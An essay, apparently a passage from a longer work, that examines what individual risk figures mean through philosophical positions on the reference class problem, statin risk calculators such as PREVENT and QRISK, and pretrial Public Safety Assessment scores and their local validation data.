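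Doctors usually talk as though each patient has a risk that treatment can lower. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, discusses a decision aid for statins, which lower cholesterol. Out of 100 low-risk patients, three would have a heart attack within 10 years without the drug and two would with it. Fuller argues that evidence-based medicine implicitly treats the 3% risk without the drug as a propensity inside the patient, and doubts that this is justified. Heart attacks come from physical processes such as a plaque rupturing in an artery, which may not involve chance. If they don't, every patient's propensity is 0% or 100%, and 3% is wrong for everybody.

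The trial didn't measure propensities in any case. Someone who examines a 100-sided die with three grey faces can work out the 3% chance of rolling grey from the die itself. A trial is more like an urn with three grey balls among 100, where the chance of drawing grey comes from counting the balls. Fuller proposes reading the 3% as a credence, or degree of belief, which is how strongly a doctor should expect a heart attack if the trial is the only evidence.

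One difficulty for the credence reading is that a statin acts on arteries, not on anyone's beliefs. Fuller raises this point to explain why doctors think in terms of propensities. The credence reading can handle it by treating 3% and 2% as answers to separate questions, what to expect without the drug and what to expect with it. We can't tell from the figures whether the statin helps everyone a little or saves one patient in 100 and does nothing for the rest.

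Devanesan replies that the trial is rarely the only evidence. The patient may also be a diabetic, a smoker or an athlete, and calling the probability a credence doesn't help the doctor choose between the rates for those groups. Fuller accepts in a note that the doctor can start from the trial's rate and update it on independent evidence. But to update on smoking, the doctor has to know how much smoking changes the risk among patients like those in the trial, and this is often unknown. Devanesan gives the example of a patient who takes two drugs. Each drug has a known effect, but together they might reinforce each other, cancel out or do harm. Devanesan holds that without evidence about the interaction, there is no rational credence to adopt.

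Devanesan would instead build a causal model of what produces the outcome, use it to estimate the propensity in the single case, and set the credence to match. This is most promising where people understand the mechanism. A pharmacologist who knows that the same enzyme breaks down two drugs may be able to predict an interaction before anyone has taken them together. The lender has no comparable knowledge of why young nurses default, so it would have to choose the causes and estimate their effects from the same few cases.

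### Whose sets count

Höltgen gives up the search for a true risk. If every probability is the output of a prediction method, it belongs to the method, not the person. Dawid had asked whether Angelina Jolie was right to treat her doctors' figure of 87% as her own risk, since it apparently came from a genetics company's website, which listed it as an upper limit. Höltgen answers that she was right, as long as she understood that the risk was constructed and depended on a model.

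On this account, such a number is useful because adding up the numbers for many people can predict a total. Suppose a lender earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $1,150 on each default, so that it breaks even at a risk of 8%. If the risk estimates for the people it approves add up to the number who default, its profit forecast will be exactly right, regardless of which people default. Höltgen proves more generally that a decision maker can predict the total value of a policy if the predictions are calibrated on each set of cases in which the outcome matters equally to that decision maker. Höltgen therefore thinks a lender only has to decide which sets it cares about and doesn't need to look for the right reference class.

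The applicant has a different interest in those sets. If the lender had applied the age rule to its 10,000 past borrowers, it would have refused everyone under 25 and made $425,000, compared with $375,000 from lending to everybody. Making an exception for the 12 young nurses would have cost it $50, because it would have earned $1,100 from the 11 who repaid and lost $1,150 on the one who didn't. The lender therefore has almost no financial reason to care how it classes young nurses, but the age rule would have denied 11 of the 12 a loan that they went on to repay.

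The new applicant would prefer a method that is calibrated on nurses, which puts her at 2%. She cares most about a set with one member, herself, but a forecast for a single event can match the outcome exactly only if it is 0% or 100%. Höltgen acknowledges that calibration is too much to hope for on a set of only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, although a method's good record still gives some reason to rely on it. Höltgen suggests being more averse to risk in such cases, and notes that this puts the patient in a different position from the doctor, who sees many patients. People whom algorithms score are in a position like the patient's.

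Höltgen also holds that people should justify policies rather than single decisions. On this view, the nurse can ask the lender to defend its policy of classing young nurses by age. But the account describes how probabilities are useful to someone with given aims, and it has no rule for weighing her aims against the lender's. The reference class problem may dissolve for one decision maker who faces many similar cases. When two parties care about different sets of cases, they still have to decide whose sets count, and they can't use calibration to decide.

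### What "your risk is 7%" can mean

Each position gives a system that reports a risk of 7% something different to mean by it, and requires different support.

| Position | Meaning of "your risk is 7%" | Support needed |
|---|---|---|
| Devanesan | Your circumstances have a 7% tendency to produce the outcome | A causal model that covers those circumstances |
| Hájek | The probability is 7% given certain facts about you | A statement of those facts and a reason to act on them |
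| Dawid | 7% is the probability at which the forecaster would bet, given the information used | A record of forecasts that passed tests against outcomes |
| Stern | This model puts you in a group where about 7% have the outcome | The group's rate, and a warning that other valid models may differ |
| Fuller | On this evidence, 7% is how strongly one should expect the outcome | No other relevant evidence about you, or a way to include it |
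| Höltgen | This method produces 7% from your record | Calibration on sets that matter for the decision |

Most people would probably understand the sentence according to Devanesan's reading, but a system trained only on other people's outcomes can rarely support that reading. The lender could truthfully tell the nurse that 12% of its past borrowers under 25 defaulted. Telling her that she has a 12% risk, without mentioning the class, would suggest that the lender had found out something about her in particular.

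## Medicine: who is offered a statin

Doctors decide whom to offer a statin by entering a patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few other facts into a published formula, which estimates the ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke. If the risk is above a set threshold, the guideline advises a statin. Between 2023 and 2026, American cardiology bodies replaced the formula and then lowered the threshold, which changed the advice for millions of people whose health was the same.

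### From the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT

From 2013, American guidelines relied on the Pooled Cohort Equations. Researchers built them from five community studies, according to *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023). They fitted separate equations for White women (11,240 people), White men (9,098), Black women (2,641) and Black men (1,647), so the outcomes of White men had no effect on a Black woman's estimate. Patients of other races had no equation of their own.

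In 2023 the American Heart Association published a replacement called PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events).

| | Pooled Cohort Equations | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 24,626 | 3,281,919 |
| Source of the data | Five community studies | 25 sets of research and medical records |
| Ages | 40 to 79 | 30 to 79 |
| Separate equations for | Each sex, Black and White | Each sex |
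| New variables | | Kidney function and statin use |
| Optional variables | | Long-term blood sugar, protein in urine, deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code |

The old cohorts had become a poor comparison for today's patients. Khan and colleagues cite changes in smoking, falling cholesterol and wider use of blood pressure drugs as reasons the older equations can overestimate risk. The larger data set also made it possible to narrow the class by kidney function. The developers of the older equations had considered this, but too few people in their cohorts had badly damaged kidneys for it to be of much use.

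The new data are also limited by short follow-up, which averaged only 4.8 years according to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* (2025). PREVENT's ten-year risks therefore rely on combining shorter records from many people.

### Why the threshold had to move too

*Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) applied both calculators to 50,123 patients who visited Vanderbilt University's primary care clinics in 2023. The average risk was 7.5% with the older equations, exactly the threshold for recommending a statin, and 3.6% with PREVENT. Among the 36,430 patients who weren't already taking statins, switching to PREVENT reduced the number eligible at that threshold by 78.2%, from 9,541 to 2,079.

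Some cardiologists, including PREVENT's lead developer, had suggested lowering the threshold to between 3% and 5%. Wright and colleagues found that a 3% threshold would make 27.5% more patients eligible than under the old system, but the effect varied greatly between groups. In the table, the average risks cover all patients, and the last column covers only those not on statins.

| Patients | Average risk, older equations | Average risk, PREVENT | Change in number eligible, 7.5% on older equations to 3% on PREVENT |
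|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.5% | 3.6% | +27.5% |
| Women | 5.5% | 3.0% | +53.7% |
| Men | 10.9% | 4.7% | +5.0% |
| White | 7.5% | 3.6% | +32.7% |
| Black | 8.5% | 3.8% | −4.7% |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 2.1% | 1.2% | −11.5% |

Lowering the threshold can't undo a change of class, because the new class doesn't reduce everyone's estimate in the same proportion. The average estimate fell by 57% for men but only 45% for women. At a threshold of 3%, about as many men are eligible as before, but about 50% more women are. Keeping the number of eligible women constant would require a higher threshold, which would exclude many of the men.

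A threshold is also hard to interpret until we know how the calculator's estimates compare with what happens to patients. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, followed 193,885 members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, for ten years. Among patients whose risk the older equations estimated at 7.5% to 10%, only 4.5% had a heart attack or stroke, as did 3.6% of those estimated at 5% to 7.5%. So for these patients, a 7.5% threshold on the old calculator corresponded to an actual risk of about 4%. Keeping 7.5% on a better calibrated calculator would have nearly doubled the risk a patient needed to qualify.

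Some doctors would have welcomed that. According to Wright and colleagues, these doctors point out that statins occasionally cause muscle problems and diabetes, and that about 78 people have to take one to prevent a single cardiovascular event. Others reply that trials show a net benefit for people with a ten-year risk as low as 3% to 5%. A better reference class wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about benefits and harms.

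The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, published in March 2026, adopted PREVENT and new thresholds together. It recommends treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and calls treatment reasonable from 3% after the doctor and patient have discussed it. At 10% or more, it recommends a high dose. Khan and Eaton summarise these rules in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

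*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) tested the combination on 6,098 people in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which enrolled Americans aged 45 to 84 from 2000 to 2002. The share with a firm recommendation for a statin fell from 55.2% to 50.4%, a far smaller change than the calculator alone would have caused.

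That small net change came from 506 people losing a recommendation and 215 gaining one. Of those who lost it, 25 (4.9%) had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues' counts imply that 12 of those who gained it (5.6%) did too. With so few events, the two rates are practically the same. The calculators also rank patients equally well. When one of two people has an event sooner, each calculator gives that person the higher estimate about 73% of the time. The new system predicts the number of events better, but these results give little sign that it is better at identifying who will have them.

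The guideline also added a second time horizon. People aged 30 to 59 with a ten-year risk below 3% can now qualify if their 30-year risk is at least 10%. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) applies all the new criteria to national survey data and estimates that the share of adults aged 30 to 79 who are eligible rises from 39.8% to 54.3%, or 11.2 million more people. About two thirds of the newly eligible depend on the 30-year rule. An earlier projection, which used PREVENT but kept the threshold at 7.5%, estimated that 14.3 million fewer people would be eligible. The time horizon therefore mattered more here than the choice of comparison group.

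### Patients who start treatment later

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. But many people in the data used to build and test risk calculators start taking statins during the follow-up. Nobody in the Kaiser study had taken a statin in the previous two years, but 48.8% filled at least one statin prescription over the next ten years.

Lee and colleagues found that this makes a large difference. Among patients with a PREVENT estimate between 7.5% and 10%, the average estimate was 8.6%, close to the observed rate of 8.1%. But the observed rate was 13.5% among those who never took a statin and 6.1% among those who did. The older equations came much closer for untreated patients. Their estimates in the same band averaged 8.6%, and the observed rate was 8.3%. Lee and colleagues conclude that relying on PREVENT alone could leave some people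 without treatment they need.

The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Lee and colleagues counted patients as treated if they collected a statin at any time before their first heart attack or stroke. Somebody who had a heart attack in the second year had at most two years to collect one, while somebody who stayed well had ten. People with early heart attacks were therefore more likely to be counted as untreated, which would raise the untreated group's rate of heart attacks even if statins did nothing. Doctors also don't prescribe statins at random.

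The reference class "people who never take a statin" is also difficult to use because nobody knows at the first appointment who will belong to it. The doctor wants to know the rate that would occur if patients like this one went untreated. Estimating that rate requires assumptions about why some people start treatment and others don't, however large the database is.

### Removing race

Khan and colleagues decided to leave race out of PREVENT before they fitted the equations. They call race a social construct and a proxy for varied life experiences, and they feared doctors would mistake a race variable for a biological cause. They included the deprivation index to capture some of the social conditions behind racial differences in heart disease.

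The objection is that Black patients have lost the most treatment. In MESA, the share of Black participants with a firm recommendation fell from 65.2% to 55.1% under the new guideline, while the share among Hispanic and Chinese participants fell by one percentage point or less. Wright and colleagues add that eligible Black patients are already less likely than White patients to take statins. But the reduction could be correct if the old estimates for Black patients were too high, so judging it requires comparing each calculator's estimates with what happens to Black patients.

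Two comparisons favour PREVENT. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) compared the calculators on 298,276 patients. The older equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, and PREVENT's estimates were closer to the observed risk in all of them. In MESA, Black participants had between 0.94 and 1.11 times as many events as PREVENT predicted, depending on the risk category. The MESA result is reassuring but not conclusive, because PREVENT's developers had used MESA data to build it and only 111 Black participants had an event.

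Other results are less favourable. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026) discusses a study of 2.5 million veterans that measured the calibration slope, which is above 1 when observed risk rises faster than predicted risk. The slope was 1.09 for all veterans but 1.29 for Black veterans, so PREVENT's estimates for Black veterans were too low. A study of 406,230 patients at Duke University's health system also found that PREVENT underestimated risk for Black patients, people in deprived areas, and those with Medicaid or no insurance. The Duke study's method tends to overstate the observed rate where many people die of other causes, so the true underestimates may be smaller.

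Harris and colleagues suspect that the error comes from how PREVENT handles deaths from other causes, which it treats as a single category although the mix of cancer, overdoses and injuries varies between populations. The researchers haven't tested this explanation, and it's unclear that it fits the direction of the error. People who die of an overdose can't have a heart attack later, so if the equations missed such deaths, their estimates of heart disease should be too high.

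Restoring race to the formula might not solve the problem either. At Duke, adding race and social factors made little difference. Racial categories can also be too broad to be useful. For example, a single adjustment for "Asian" would be wrong for both Southeast Asian and Korean patients. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, found that PREVENT overestimated total cardiovascular risk by 18% among Asian patients overall, but by 4% among Southeast Asian patients and 39% among Korean patients.

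Race adds some information in certain populations. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) describes a model that includes it. Over three years, 35.9% of the Black patients had a cardiovascular event, compared with 20.7% of the White patients. But in a simplified version of the model, being Black raised the odds by only 12%, so the other variables seem to account for most of the gap.

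The deprivation index is a weak substitute because it gives everyone in a ZIP code the same score. Reddy, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, support removing race but cite a Michigan analysis in which ZIP codes alone placed 49% of the population in the wrong municipality. At Vanderbilt, including the index lowered the average estimate only for non-Black patients, which offset part of the difference in eligibility.

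These studies give reason to doubt that PREVENT is accurate for Black patients everywhere, but on balance they don't justify returning to the older equations, which overestimated the number of events in Black patients as well as in others. A health system can check PREVENT's accuracy without putting race in the formula, by comparing predicted and observed event rates among its own Black patients. Harris and colleagues recommend such checks before adopting PREVENT.

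### England's QRISK and the calendar

British risk calculators, by contrast, include ethnicity. Wright and colleagues note that QRISK2, released in 2008, uses both self-identified ethnicity and the deprivation of the patient's area, as does its successor, QRISK3. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance for England, switched its recommendation from QRISK2 to QRISK3 in 2023 and kept the threshold for offering a statin at 10%.

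Before that switch, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a patient's estimate depended on the modeller's choices. The researchers used the records of 3.86 million patients in England and began with a model with the same variables as QRISK2. They then added, in stages, the extra variables in QRISK3, other health information such as anxiety and the number of prescriptions, the calendar year, and the region. Finally, they changed how they filled in missing measurements.

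Of the women with a risk of 9% to 10% in the first model, 95% had estimates between 8.0% and 13.5% with the QRISK3 variables, and between 4.4% and 16.3% in the last model. Yet the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87. The two intensive-care models that Stern discussed disagreed in much the same way, but here one team built every model from the same records.

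The calendar year made the biggest difference. For people with otherwise identical records, the rate of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year. Over the study period, 1998 to 2015, that decline halved the rate. A model that ignores the date compares a patient in 2015 partly with people who had twice the risk. Pate and colleagues estimated that 6.65 million people in England were above the 10% threshold in 2016 and that the last model would move 57% of them, about 3.8 million, below it.

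Some of the decline may have come from statins themselves, in which case it would not be a reason to stop offering them. But Pate and colleagues found an even steeper decline among people already taking statins, so wider prescribing probably isn't the whole explanation. They also warn that changes in how the database was used could have contributed.

Risk also varied by region. A woman in the North West had about 30% more risk than a woman in London with the same record. Fewer than four in ten patients had a cholesterol ratio on record. QRISK fills in a missing ratio with the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, which is another hidden choice of reference class.

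### Narrowing the class with new evidence

The 2026 American guideline treats the calculator's estimate as a starting point. Khan and Eaton describe its three steps, "Calculate, Personalize, Reclassify". After calculating the risk, the doctor considers facts that PREVENT leaves out, such as a family history of early heart disease, inflammatory illness, pre-eclampsia, early menopause, or a high level of lipoprotein(a), an inherited type of cholesterol particle. If the decision is still unclear, a CT scan can measure the calcium in the patient's coronary arteries.

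Each step places the patient in a narrower class. Among MESA participants whose PREVENT estimate was below 5%, those with a family history of early disease had an event rate of 3.1%, compared with 1.7% for those without. The rates were 3.3% for participants with elevated lipoprotein(a) and 1.8% for those without. They differed little between women with early menopause (2.1%) and those without (1.8%), and only six women with early menopause had an event.

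Saldivar Murphy and colleagues also report that 88.9% of the participants below 5% who had an event had at least one of these risk factors. But the factors are so common that, if they occurred independently of one another, about 80% of everyone below 5% would have at least one. A doctor who prescribed a statin to anyone with such a factor would treat most low-risk patients.

The scan separates patients much better. These are the results for MESA participants whose PREVENT risk estimate was between 3% and 5%, the range in which the guideline leaves the decision open.

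| Calcium score | People | Ten-year event rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 594 | 2.4% | 1.4% to 3.9% |
| 1 to 99 | 276 | 3.6% | 2.0% to 6.5% |
| 100 or more | 201 | 8.4% | 5.2% to 13.1% |

Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* gives the guideline's rules for the scan. A patient who scores zero and would rather avoid a statin can reasonably wait and have another scan in three to seven years, unless they smoke or have certain other risk factors. The guideline recommends treatment for any score above zero, particularly for scores of 100 or more.

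The estimate for the narrower class is less precise. The interval for scores of 1 to 99 runs from below 3%, where the guideline would usually advise only a healthier lifestyle, to above 5%, where it would recommend a statin. The observed rate of 3.6% is also lower than the 5% at which the guideline recommends treatment for people who haven't had a scan, so a patient with a little calcium gets firmer advice than an unscanned patient with a higher estimated risk. The threshold has therefore changed along with the class. That may be justified, because calcium shows that the disease has already begun and ten years is a short time in which to count its effects.

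A scan also takes an extra appointment and exposes the patient to X-rays, and a score of zero leads to further scans. Khan and colleagues left imaging out of PREVENT partly because of its cost and because no guideline recommended scanning the general population. MESA participants were also scanned routinely, whereas doctors using the guideline will mainly scan patients they are unsure about. Those patients may differ in symptoms or family history from MESA volunteers with the same score.

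## Bail: one score, different rates in different places

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. Many judges see a risk score before deciding. The most widely used is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which hundreds of localities in at least 26 states have adopted (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025, *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*). Two people with the same age, charge and record get the same score anywhere in the country, but the share of people with that score who miss court or are arrested again varies from place to place.

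### Nine factors and three outcomes

The PSA covers three outcomes before trial: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts that use the tool, lists nine factors, some of which count in more than one way. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a validation study for Multnomah County, Oregon, gives the points for each factor.

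| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under | | 2 | |
| Current charge is violent | | | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or under | | | 1 |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any past conviction | 1 | | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | | 1 | |
| Past felony conviction | | 1 | |
| Past violent convictions (one or two / more) | | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
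| Missed court in the past two years (once / more) | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | | |
| Past sentence to incarceration | | 2 | |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The points for missing court and for a new arrest are each converted to a score from 1 to 6. For a new arrest, for example, three or four points give a score of 3, and nine or more give a 6. Four or more points for violence trigger a "violence flag". As in Burgess's parole table, people with little in common can share a score. A 21-year-old with one misdemeanour conviction has three points for a new arrest, and so does a 45-year-old with no convictions who was already awaiting trial on another charge.

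*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), a validation study for New Mexico, reports that researchers built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions. The developer's fact sheet, *Public Safety Assessment* (Laura and John Arnold Foundation, 2016), gives 1.5 million cases. The smaller figure probably counts only defendants released before trial, since people in jail can't miss court.

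The PSA is a points formula. Its developers fixed the factors and points in advance, and a clerk could add them up by hand. A machine learning model trained on the same records would face the same problems, because it would learn from the same mixture of places and the same incomplete outcomes. It would probably also be harder to correct, because a learned model usually gives a percentage that already averages over all the places in its training data, whereas the PSA gives a score and a court has to look up what that score has meant locally.

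### The same score in three places

Validation studies compare the scores with what defendants went on to do. The table gives the share of people with each outcome in New Mexico, Multnomah County, and McLean County, Illinois. Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020) examined McLean County in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*.

| Outcome and score | New Mexico | Multnomah County | McLean County |
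|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court, score 1 | 10.0% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Missed court, score 6 | 51.5% | 43.2% | 51.8% |
| New arrest, score 1 | 8.0% | 7.5% | 4% |
| New arrest, score 6 | 40.4% | 32.4% | 30% |
| New violent arrest, no flag | 4.7% | 5.8% | 4% |
| New violent arrest, flag | 12.7% | 10.1% | 13% |

In all three places, people with the highest scores fail far more often than people with the lowest, so the PSA separates groups with different risks. But the rates in different places don't differ by a constant amount that a court could add or subtract. Defendants in Multnomah County missed court more often than those in New Mexico at a missed-court score of 2 (25.5% against 16.8%), but less often at a score of 5 (43.6% against 50.0%).

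The range widens with New Jersey, where 53% of defendants with a new-arrest score of 6 faced new charges before trial, according to APPR's *PSA Research*. Suppose a national handbook gave judges the simple average of the four rates for a score of 6, which is 39%. A judge in McLean County would then overestimate the local rate by nine percentage points, and a judge in New Jersey would underestimate it by 14. If both judges imposed strict supervision on groups with a rate above 35%, the McLean County judge would impose it on a group whose local rate is 30%. The New Jersey judge would make the same decision with either figure, but might wrongly believe that most defendants with a 6 face no new charges before trial.

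Some of these differences come from how each place counts failures, so a judge who uses a rate from another place is also using that place's definition of failure. Severson and colleagues studied only felony cases and counted any new arrest or criminal charge. Lovins and Magnuson included misdemeanours and counted new bookings into jail. In McLean County, Greiner and colleagues counted a new arrest only if the charge could lead to incarceration. They couldn't get statewide arrest records, so they would have missed many arrests elsewhere in Illinois.

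A state can also be too broad a class. The New Mexico figures come from two judicial districts, with 76% of the cases from the Thirteenth. Defendants missed court in 21.1% of cases there, compared with 35.0% in the First District, which includes Santa Fe. Defendants in the First District have higher scores, by about half a point on average, but judging by the combined data, that explains only four or five percentage points of the gap and leaves about nine unexplained. A judge in Santa Fe who used the combined table would therefore probably underestimate the risk of a missed court date at a given score.

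Narrowing the class further soon makes the estimated rates less precise. The magistrate court in Cuba, a village in the Thirteenth District, contributed 373 cases, of which 27% involved a missed court date. If the cases were spread evenly over the six scores, there would be about 62 for each, and the 95% interval around a rate of 27% would run from about 18% to 40%. That interval includes the New Mexico rates for both a score of 3 and a score of 4.

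In some places the score itself predicts poorly, and good national results would not reveal this. In Pennington County, South Dakota, Zottola and colleagues found that the missed-court score did a poor job of distinguishing people who missed court from people who didn't. They also found that both scores they tested predicted outcomes less well for Native Americans, who make up about 10% of the county's population but half of its jail population. They recommended that the county stop using the missed-court score to set release conditions.

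### Only released defendants can fail

Every rate in these studies describes defendants whom a court released. Nobody knows how many of the detained defendants would have missed court or committed an offence. Greiner and colleagues point out that this can make a good score look bad. If judges detain the most dangerous people with a score of 6, the safer ones remain in the data.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 100 defendants with a score of 6, 50 would be arrested again if the judge released everyone. The judge uses other information, such as threats to witnesses, to detain 40 of them, 30 of whom would have been arrested again. Of the 60 who go free, 20 are arrested, so the county's table gives a rate of 33%. A neighbouring county with identical defendants and a judge who releases everyone would report 50%. Based on the first county's data alone, the rate for all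 100 could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many of the detained people would have been arrested again.

Differences between places may reflect the judges as much as the defendants. Release rates range from 60% in Fulton County, Georgia, to about 81% in McLean County. Judges also don't always follow the score. APPR reports that nearly 40% of the people detained in Fulton County had missed-court scores of 1 or 2. Either the judges knew something that the PSA leaves out, or they were detaining many low-risk people, and we can't tell which from the outcomes of released defendants.

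Missing records make the class narrower still. Zottola and colleagues began with 20,326 cases in Pennington County and could use only 4,570. They had to drop 8,320 cases that were still open and 2,956 in which a judge had set bail but the data didn't show whether the defendant had paid it. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues meant to include only released defendants, but their summary of the sample lists 83% as released. If the rest stayed in jail and were counted as successes, the failure rates among released defendants would be about a fifth higher than published.

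The rates also depend on what courts do after release. Judges in New Mexico ordered supervision for 39% of the defendants in the sample, and Multnomah County uses the scores to decide how closely to monitor people. A low failure rate at a high score could mean that monitoring works. Doctors face the same difficulty with patients who start taking statins after their risk assessment, except that in bail the score itself influences the monitoring.

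### Arrests are not offences

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the studies count arrests. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. Suppose 30% of defendants with a certain score offend before trial in each of two counties. If police arrest a third of the offenders in one county and half in the other, the new-arrest rates will be 10% and 15%, even though defendants offend at the same rate in both.

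Policing also affects the scores, because convictions and pending charges begin with arrests. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) models two groups in which 3% of people would commit a violent offence. A tool counts ten risk markers, such as past arrests, and flags people who have enough of them. Among people who won't offend, each marker appears in 15% of the lightly policed group and 35% of the heavily policed group. The tool wrongly flags 1.1% of these people in the first group and 14.8% in the second. Of everyone it flags, 64% in the first group would offend, compared with 11% in the second.

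The size of this gap depends on the generous assumption that people who will offend have equally many markers in both groups. Heavy policing would presumably add to their records too. When Pollanen makes each marker about 10% more common among offenders in the heavily policed group, the gap shrinks only slightly. But 10% is a small increase compared with the more than twofold increase the model assumes for everybody else. The model makes it plausible that the same score indicates a lower risk of offending where police are more active, but it doesn't establish how much lower.

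### Flags for rare violence

Most people with a violence flag are not arrested for violence before trial. The proportion who aren't is 87% in New Mexico and about 90% in Multnomah County, where officials leave the flag out of the report that judges receive. Pollanen argues that this is largely unavoidable when violence is rare. The reasoning uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a tool flags people who will have the outcome than people who won't. By Bayes' theorem,

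odds of the outcome after a flag = likelihood ratio × odds before it.

In New Mexico, about 5.7% of all defendants in the sample had a new violent arrest, or odds of roughly 1 to 16. Among flagged defendants, the odds were about 1 to 7, so the flag's likelihood ratio was about 2.4. For a flag to be right half the time, the ratio would have to be about 16. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. Pollanen also uses lower base rates, and to be right half the time a tool would need a ratio of 49 at a base rate of 2%, or 19 at 5%.

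This arithmetic is correct, and it applies to a neural network as much as to a points formula. Replacing the score with accurate local percentages wouldn't help, because the same people would still rank highest. Detained defendants complicate the argument, because if they are more dangerous than the people judges release, the true base rate is higher and the required ratio is lower. Pollanen says this makes the analysis more conservative, but it has the opposite effect. Current tools would still fall short, since even doubling a base rate of 3% would leave the required ratio at about 16.

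The claim that no tool will do much better is less certain, because it rests on the performance of existing tools. Most of these use similar criminal records, and better information could raise the ratio. The arithmetic also doesn't determine when detention is justified, and Pollanen offers 50% only as a point of comparison. Someone who thinks a 13% risk of serious violence justifies detention could accept all these figures and still use the flag, but would have to defend detaining about eight people to prevent one violent arrest.

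### Error margins for one person

Researchers in forensic psychology have long disputed whether a group's rate can be applied to one of its members at all. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke examined the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 35% of 116 offenders committed another violent act. Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual in it. They concluded that errors of that size were "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless".

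Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, explain where the second interval came from. Both intervals use a standard formula,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.35 and n = 116, it gives the interval for the group. For the individual, Hart and colleagues kept p at 0.35 and set n to 1.

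That calculation makes no sense, because a sample of one person can only have a reoffending rate of 0% or 100%, not 35%. The formula is also an approximation that becomes unreliable in tiny samples. If the true risk is 20%, its supposed 95% interval for a single observation contains that value only 80% of the time. Most importantly, changing n doesn't change what the formula estimates, which is still the group's rate. Setting n to 1 only shows how uncertain that estimate would be if researchers had studied one person.

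Hart and colleagues also argued that the intervals for the nine groups overlapped so much that only three levels of risk were distinct. Imrey and Dawid fitted a model that used the upward trend across all nine categories and found five distinct levels. Larger studies would narrow the intervals further, so the uncertainty about a group's rate is a practical problem.

More data can't always resolve uncertainty about an individual's risk. Imrey and Dawid imagine two populations of offenders in which 60% reoffend. In the first, everyone has a 60% risk, while in the second, 60% are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If researchers pick two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, the chance that exactly one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. Larger samples match too, so no amount of data can distinguish the two populations if researchers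 observe each person only once.

So the worry remains despite the mistake in the calculation. The data don't limit how far an individual's risk may be from the group's rate, and Imrey and Dawid conclude that a valid interval for the individual's risk can't exist without repeated observations or further assumptions. *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) makes a similar argument about models of survival times, which can predict well without identifying anyone's own risk. Imrey and Dawid nevertheless deny that the scores are useless. A category's rate can be the best available estimate for a new member when nothing else relevant is known about them, and predictions that are often wrong about individuals can benefit a population.

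Missed court dates are better than violence for studying individual differences, because many people go through the courts more than once. In *Closer than they appear* (2022), Kristian Lum, David Dunson and James Johndrow analyzed Kentucky court records that covered people over time. Their statistical model allowed people with the same recorded traits to have different probabilities of missing court. They found that these probabilities varied widely within a risk group, and that the uncertainty about any one person was large compared with the differences between the groups' averages. The groups therefore often separated people whose risks were not meaningfully different. This supports part of what Hart and colleagues suspected, with data that can be used to test it.

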